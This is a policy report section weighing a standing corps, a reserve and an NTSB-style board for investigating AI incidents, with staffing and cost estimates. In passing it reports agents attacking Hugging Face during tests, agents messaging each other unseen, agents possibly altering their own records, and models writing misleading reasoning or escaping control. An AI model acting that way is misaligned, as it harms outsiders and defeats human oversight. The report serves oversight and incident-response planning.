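The incident rate in Anthropic's searches depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about 21 per million. After the second, the total was four in 481 million, or about 8 per billion. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the wider search added hundreds of millions of transcripts with no sign of internet access, in which Claude had little chance to harm an outsider. The first rate is the better guide to the risk from agents that can reach the internet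 during hacking tests, even though the first search missed a case.

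## Could a standing corps staff AI incident response?

The outside investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 depended on three people who had the time and whom the company was willing to let in. Several proposals would give governments their own investigators, or at least a list of experts to call.

### The designs on offer

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) sets out a detailed proposal for a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofit organizations. They would get security clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and train together perhaps twice a year. In a crisis they would become special government employees, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. LawAI argues that hundreds of permanent specialists would cost too much, and that the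 people with the most current skills mostly work outside government.

The US government has ordered a reserve of its own. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. OPM published a draft recruitment website on 1 December and quickly took it down, according to Wolfram's *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which retells a report by *The Washington Sun*. OPM said it had published the page by mistake. The draft asked for US citizens with security clearances who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. According to the draft, OPM was still working on conflict-of-interest rules, so the reserve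 probably has no members yet.

It is unclear whether this reserve would investigate cases like those of July 2026. The memorandum defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage" in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks. That describes systems that break or are attacked, whereas the agents in July were performing very well at something nobody had asked them to do. The public text also does not assign incident response to anyone, although the classified annex it provides for might.

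The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* favors permanent staff. It proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, and giving it separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, compared with CAISI's budget of $10 million in mid-2025. Its emergency work would mainly be rapid threat assessments for the president, a different task from finding out why a model misbehaved. CAISI's position has since become less secure. In June 2026, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reported that the latest executive order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting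 role.

Another model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. The Federation suggests studying whether the government needs an AI incident reporting system with subpoena powers like the NTSB's. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a stronger system in which developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours, and a government agency could examine the AI system, find the cause and require every relevant developer to make changes.

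| Design | Who does the work | Practice between emergencies | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps on the EIS pattern | Full-time investigators on two-year terms, with permanent supervisors | Minor incidents all year | None; works by invitation |
| National AI Reserve Corps | Experts with other jobs | Exercises about twice a year | Whatever the agency it assists has |
| Strategic reserve | Experts with other jobs | Not announced | Whatever the agency it assists has |
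| Board like the NTSB | Career investigators | Minor incidents all year | Subpoenas and entry to premises |
| Emergency directorate in CAISI | Permanent technical staff | Testing models, if the directorates share staff | None at first |

Public health plays a small part in these proposals. LawAI cites the COVID-19 response as a precedent for emergency contracts, but its reserve is modeled on military reservists and the Surge Capacity Force of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Ortega draws partly on rules that CDC helps enforce for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. None of the proposals uses the EIS as a model, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

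Like the EIS, the NTSB is a standing corps with steady routine work. Most of the accidents it investigates involve small private planes, which gives its staff practice between airline disasters. The main differences are that NTSB investigators stay for a career and the agency doesn't need an invitation to investigate.

### How many investigators, and how much practice

A standing corps makes sense only if there are enough cases to keep it busy. The number of full-time investigators needed is

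investigators = *N* × *T* × *D* / *W*

where *N* is the number of cases a year, *T* the number of people on each, *D* the working days each case takes, and *W* the days a year that one person can spend on cases. Setting *W* at 150 leaves 110 weekdays for training, leave and other duties.

METR's work at OpenAI suggests the low values for *T* and *D*. Three people published their report 20 working days after their first visit. But that investigation did not cover training or safeguards, and METR thinks a full one could take months, so the high estimate assumes six people for 90 working days. METR's and OpenAI's lists together contain about 60 incidents. The lists cover different periods and their total is not a yearly rate, but 60 is a reasonable high value for *N*. The low value, ten a year, would cover only the most serious incidents.

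| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| People on each case | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Working days per case | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Person-days a year | 600 | 4,800 | 32,400 |
| Investigators needed | 4 | 32 | 216 |
| Cases per investigator per year | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

The high estimate is 54 times the low one, so the estimates are too far apart to serve as a forecast. They still help answer LawAI's objection about cost, which concerns hundreds of specialists for every kind of AI crisis, because only the high estimate requires hundreds of investigators. The Federation's budget is roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year for each technical employee, including secure computers, so the middle estimate would cost about $27 million to $33 million a year. That is about three times what CAISI had in mid-2025 but modest by federal agency standards.

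The last row is the same for any number of incidents because, in a corps just large enough for its workload, each investigator handles *W*/*D* cases a year. More incidents would require a larger corps, but each member would get more practice only if investigations were shorter. At 40 days per case, investigators would get about as much practice as EIS officers, who work on an estimated three to six investigations a year. At 90 days, they would get much less.

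A corps also has to handle several cases at once. Between 20 and 30 July 2026, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own tests, the UK's AISI discovered an incident of its own, and Anthropic disclosed three more incidents. Sending a team to each of OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic would have taken 9 to 18 people. A corps of four, the low estimate, could have staffed only one team, while a corps of 32 could have sent four people to each organization and kept 20 for other work.

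A reserve could do the same work in principle. If employers released each reservist for 20 days a year, replacing the 32 full-time staff needed for the middle workload would take 240 reservists, all with clearances and training. For ten short cases a year, 30 would be enough. A reserve suits rare crises, but a standing corps becomes more attractive as the number of cases grows.

Nobody knows how steady the supply of cases would be. The number of Epi-Aids ranged from 62 to 104 a year over a decade, but there is no comparable series for AI incidents. The known cases depend heavily on what developers look for and choose to publish. A few improvements in how developers isolate their tests might prevent most incidents of the July type. New kinds would probably replace them as people give agents more to do, but that is a guess, and a government hiring officers for two-year terms would be relying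 on it.

Minor AI incidents seem to be good practice for serious ones. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another in May, two months before the attack. Anyone who had investigated those messages would have practiced most of the skills METR's team later needed, and might have prevented the attack. However, the importance of the messages is much easier to see in hindsight.

Investigating small AI incidents may also be worth more than investigating a small outbreak. Contaminated ice cream at a supper harms only the people who were there, whereas a fault from a model's training is present in every copy of the model, and those copies run for thousands of customers. There is little direct evidence that routine outbreak work makes officers better in emergencies. Even if such evidence were also lacking for AI investigators, their routine work could still be worth doing.

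An AI corps would depend less on new cases for teaching than the EIS does. If the developer keeps the model available, trainees can rerun an old incident with one detail changed, as AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5. But trainees can't learn from a rerun how to deal with a company that hands over 285 selected transcripts when the investigation needs more than a thousand.

### Entering without an invitation

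The EIS model fits AI worst on access. A health department that invites CDC has seldom caused the outbreak, but the company that holds the evidence about an AI incident usually built the system under suspicion. It can refuse access or agree only to questions that avoid its weakest points. Government testers also depend on companies' goodwill. In August 2026, the US government's model-testing program was voluntary. An official of the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role in the program, did not say which companies took part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

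A corps without legal powers could still investigate when victims invited it. Hugging Face, for example, could have asked for help on the day it announced the break-in. Investigators could have learned from its logs what the intruders did and which credentials they used, but not how the agents reasoned. Only OpenAI could have provided the models for a rerun.

Federal law allows National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators to enter an accident site, inspect records and subpoena witnesses and documents. It also bars the use of the board's own reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. The board can recommend changes but can't order them. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration do that, and the board can criticize those regulators too.

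Ortega would let one agency both find the cause and require the remedy. This would produce quicker changes, but a company's engineers may speak less freely to someone who can impose costs on their employer. An agency that has approved a developer's safeguards may also be slow to conclude that they failed. Separating the two jobs, as the US does with the NTSB, is probably better for learning the truth, provided that a regulator acts on the investigators' recommendations.

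An AI incident is much easier to hide than a plane crash, so an AI board would also need the power to require incident reports. Under Ortega's plan, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The rule would cover near misses, which laws like California's mostly leave out.

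The plan has two weaknesses. The developer writes the claims, and little that happens could count as evidence against a vague one. The plan also covers only publicly available models, while most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for models used internally, and after July 2026 that extension looks essential.

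Investigators' power to enter a developer's premises is of little use if the evidence is gone. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and a similar rule for AI would require developers to keep complete transcripts and a working copy of the model. Developers are right to restrict access to a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the attack, but a law could require them to let investigators run it under supervision.

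Investigators would still need the developer's help, because running a model outside the company creates a risk of theft. The Federation cites an estimate by other researchers that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for such tests, but they would have to be housed in a highly secure facility, which takes a long time to build. In the meantime, investigators could follow the NTSB, which lets a manufacturer's engineers help collect the facts under the board's direction but keeps them out of the analysis. An AI developer's staff could run experiments for investigators on the same terms.

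Secret evidence would limit what the public learns, but less than it did when OpenAI decided which non-public details to remove from METR's report. The NTSB can publish a trade secret when public safety requires it, normally after hearing the company's objections. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have objected to publishing a detail, but the investigators would have decided whether to publish it.

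Even legal powers would leave some gaps. The NTSB typically takes a year or more to finish its report on a major crash, and if an AI investigation took that long, the developer might have replaced the model by then. An AI board would need to publish the basic facts within weeks and the full explanation later, the order METR also suggests. An American subpoena would also be hard to enforce against a developer in another country.

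### Method, supervision and graduates

Epidemiologists follow much the same steps everywhere, and every EIS class since 1951 has worked through the same case study of an outbreak at a church supper. AI investigators have no such standard. OpenAI and METR disagreed about the agents' main motive, and there was no agreed protocol for which experiments should settle the question. Databases even differ in how they count incidents.

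Experts consider a shared method for incident response cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness, and sharing incident information came second for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, although RAND, a research organization, had independent reviewers check for bias. The rankings concern AI security in general and do not cover who should respond to incidents.

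The lack of a shared method is more a reason to create a corps than an obstacle to one, because a corps could develop the method as it worked. People who move from one developer to another can see which steps work at all of them, while a company's own staff see only that company's incidents. Reservists who meet twice a year would find it hard to keep a common procedure up to date.

Supervision is a harder problem. EIS officers can investigate a disease they have never seen because a specialist from headquarters guides them. Few people have led an outside investigation of an AI incident, and most of those known to have done so work at METR, Redwood Research or AISI. New epidemiology programs abroad faced the same shortage and borrowed experienced advisers for their first few years. An AI corps could also borrow a few senior investigators, but four or five people could not supervise 30 beginners,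 so the first classes would have to be small.

An AI corps would also have to keep its supervisors. If it had plenty of investigators but nobody who understood how developers train models, it could fail as CDC did when Milwaukee asked for help with lead.

EIS graduates mostly take public health jobs, many of them in the health departments that later ask CDC for help. Graduates of an AI corps would often go to work for developers. They would know which records to preserve and whom to call, which would make later investigations easier. But an investigator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to treat it leniently now. A ban on taking such jobs for a year or two after leaving the corps would reduce the temptation but also deter some good applicants.

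### Pay, conflicts and clearances

LawAI doubts that the government could match what AI companies pay, and legal caps on government pay prevent it from trying. The military draft supplied the EIS with its first class of physicians, but no draft will send machine-learning researchers to an AI corps, so the early EIS doesn't show how to solve this problem.

There are better reasons to think that a small corps could recruit. The federal Tech Force, which OPM started in 2025, also offers two-year terms. Robles (2026) reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that it had taken on about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026. A leading AI developer probably wouldn't compete for most of them, so this shows only that technologists will accept short government jobs. AISI's inquiry into Mythos 5 is stronger evidence, because a public body found people able to do that work. A corps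 with 20 posts on two-year terms would need ten recruits a year, who might accept lower pay for experience that few other employers can offer.

The choice of agency would affect recruitment too. Researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a program run by DHS, because of its bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work. A reserve that advises the Defense Department may meet similar resistance. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others have argued for putting model evaluation under a civilian agency instead of the NSA.

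Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for a reserve than for a standing corps. Many AI experts own shares or options in their employer, and few would sell them to do a few weeks of government work. OPM says that its volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That rule may work when a hostile government has attacked a power grid, but it works badly when the question is what a developer did wrong, because most reservists from industry would come from that company or one of its few competitors. The company would be reluctant to show a competitor's employee how it trains its models. LawAI adds that a company whose model had contributed to a crisis could limit the damage to its reputation by joining the government's response.

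LawAI suggests barring reservists from certain information and granting waivers case by case. These measures could let a company's engineers help contain an attack, but would not make an investigation's findings credible to outsiders. A full-time investigator could sell any shares on joining and then work on any company's case. Academics and nonprofit staff would also have fewer financial conflicts, so a reserve for investigations should draw mainly on them.

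Security clearances cause delay under any design. According to LawAI, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence often takes a year or more. People who aren't US citizens can't get a clearance, although they make up a large share of the country's AI experts. A government can clear people before a crisis, but it would have to clear 240 reservists to do the work of 32 full-time staff. Many investigations may not need cleared staff, because a developer's transcripts are commercial secrets, which a confidentiality agreement can cover. A corps could use non-citizens on those cases and keep a smaller cleared group for the rest.

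The reserve also needs practice. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge, because their members have seldom worked together or inside government. Uganda's medical reserve partly met the need for practice because hospital doctors treat patients every day. AI engineers also keep their technical skills fresh at work, but few of their jobs include rebuilding the timeline of an incident, interviewing staff who may be at fault, or checking whether an agent has altered its own records. Two exercises a year provide much less practice than the three or four cases a year in the middle estimate.

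Outside experts also need someone in government who can judge their advice. Federal guidance requires agencies to have enough expertise of their own to evaluate a contractor's work and develop alternatives, and the same reasoning applies to reservists. Wolfram cites the Federation's Loren DeJonge Schulman, who considers temporary advisers a "band aid" and not enough on their own. Cuts to the federal workforce have made it harder to keep this expertise in government. Horizon reports that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff in a year.

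### Skills that date and machines that read

An epidemiologist trained in 1980 could still investigate an outbreak at a church supper today. AI methods change much faster, and LawAI argues that the most current expertise typically belongs to people working at the frontier of the technology. Two-year terms would partly solve this, because half the corps would have arrived from research or industry within the past year. Some skills will also probably remain useful for many years, such as preserving evidence, comparing cases with controls and noticing what a company has left out.

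The investigators' main technique, reading the agents' written reasoning, may not last as long. METR relied largely on that reasoning for its conclusions about motive. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, or learn to write misleading reasoning, experience with today's transcripts will lose much of its value. A standing corps would notice such a change during its routine cases, while a reserve might not discover it until an emergency.

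AI tools could eliminate much of the work this estimate assumes. METR already had a model read most of the transcripts, so the low figure of 20 days reflects a good deal of automation. Better tools might cut a full investigation from 90 days to 20, in which case assigning six people to each of 60 cases would require 48 investigators instead of 216. But the tools could also find many more incidents, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests, and investigating them could take up the time saved.

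People currently have to check the tools closely, as METR found when it relied on one of the models under investigation. A public corps could run several developers' models on the same evidence and examine where they disagreed, if the law allowed this without the company's consent.

Even if the tools became fully reliable, people would still have to negotiate access, question staff and decide when the evidence was good enough to act on. EIS officers learn judgment partly from tedious work such as interviewing patients one by one. The equivalent for an AI investigator is reading transcripts, which is what AI does fastest. If beginners only review AI summaries, they may never learn to notice a bad one. A corps could require each trainee to read a sample of transcripts in full before seeing the model's summary. Or it could hire fewer, more experienced people and give up most of the apprenticeship,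 which would make it more like the NTSB than the EIS.

### A mixed design

The comparison supports a small standing corps with the NTSB's powers and a reserve for large emergencies. With a staff of 32, the middle estimate, the corps might consist of 20 investigators on two-year terms and 12 permanent specialists in training methods, computer security and evidence. That is a high proportion of permanent staff, but without them the corps could not supervise beginners or keep its knowledge of earlier cases.

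The corps should investigate the most serious incidents and a random sample of minor ones. The sample would provide practice and teaching cases, and it would show how often incidents that developers consider minor are more serious than they thought. Developers would have to report incidents in tests as well as in public use, and to preserve the transcripts and the model. The corps would publish the basic facts within a month and the cause once known. A separate regulator would decide which changes to require.

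The reserve would consist mainly of former corps members, academics and nonprofit staff, with company engineers on a separate list for containment work. Reservists could join a real investigation in place of one of their exercises. If each of 30 cases a year took two reservists for ten days, a reserve of 120 people would average one case per person every two years. That is little practice, but it would let reservists meet the permanent staff and learn how an investigation runs.

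Part of this could start before Congress passes a law. Anthropic has already agreed to give METR wide access to its four incidents, and CAISI has voluntary agreements with leading developers. A few government investigators could join such inquiries as trainees. This would test whether outsiders with a few months of training can contribute. It would also show how long a full investigation takes, which is the most uncertain number in the estimate, but not what happens when a company refuses access.

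One risk of this design is that developers might look less carefully for incidents if every discovery triggered an investigation. The protection against lawsuits and the penalties for failing to monitor would help, but a company could still define its searches narrowly. Another risk is that several quiet years could leave 32 people with too little to do, and Congress might then cut the corps just as more capable models arrived. The random sample of minor incidents would protect against this only as long as someone kept reporting them.

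Political control is also a threat. In 2025 the executive branch dismissed CDC specialists whose programs Congress had funded, so a budget alone would not protect an AI corps. A law requiring a minimum number of posts, for both permanent specialists and investigators, would be safer. Investigators whose work might embarrass both a large company and an administration that favors it would face opposition that the EIS has seldom met.

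The corps would also be too small to contain a major emergency. If rogue agents spread through thousands of companies' networks, 32 investigators could not clear them out, just as 160 EIS officers could not trace the contacts of every COVID-19 patient. That work would fall to the companies' own security staff, cloud providers and the cybersecurity agencies. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) judged how well governments could act in a range of imagined AI crises in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. In the vast majority of cases, they thought a capability would not be usable in time without preparation. The gap was wider for loss of control over an AI system than for biological or cyber attacks, where existing institutions could help. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute.

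The researchers made these ratings themselves, rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and treat the results as provisional. If the ratings are roughly right, a government could have excellent investigators and still fail because nobody had the authority to order a data center to shut down.
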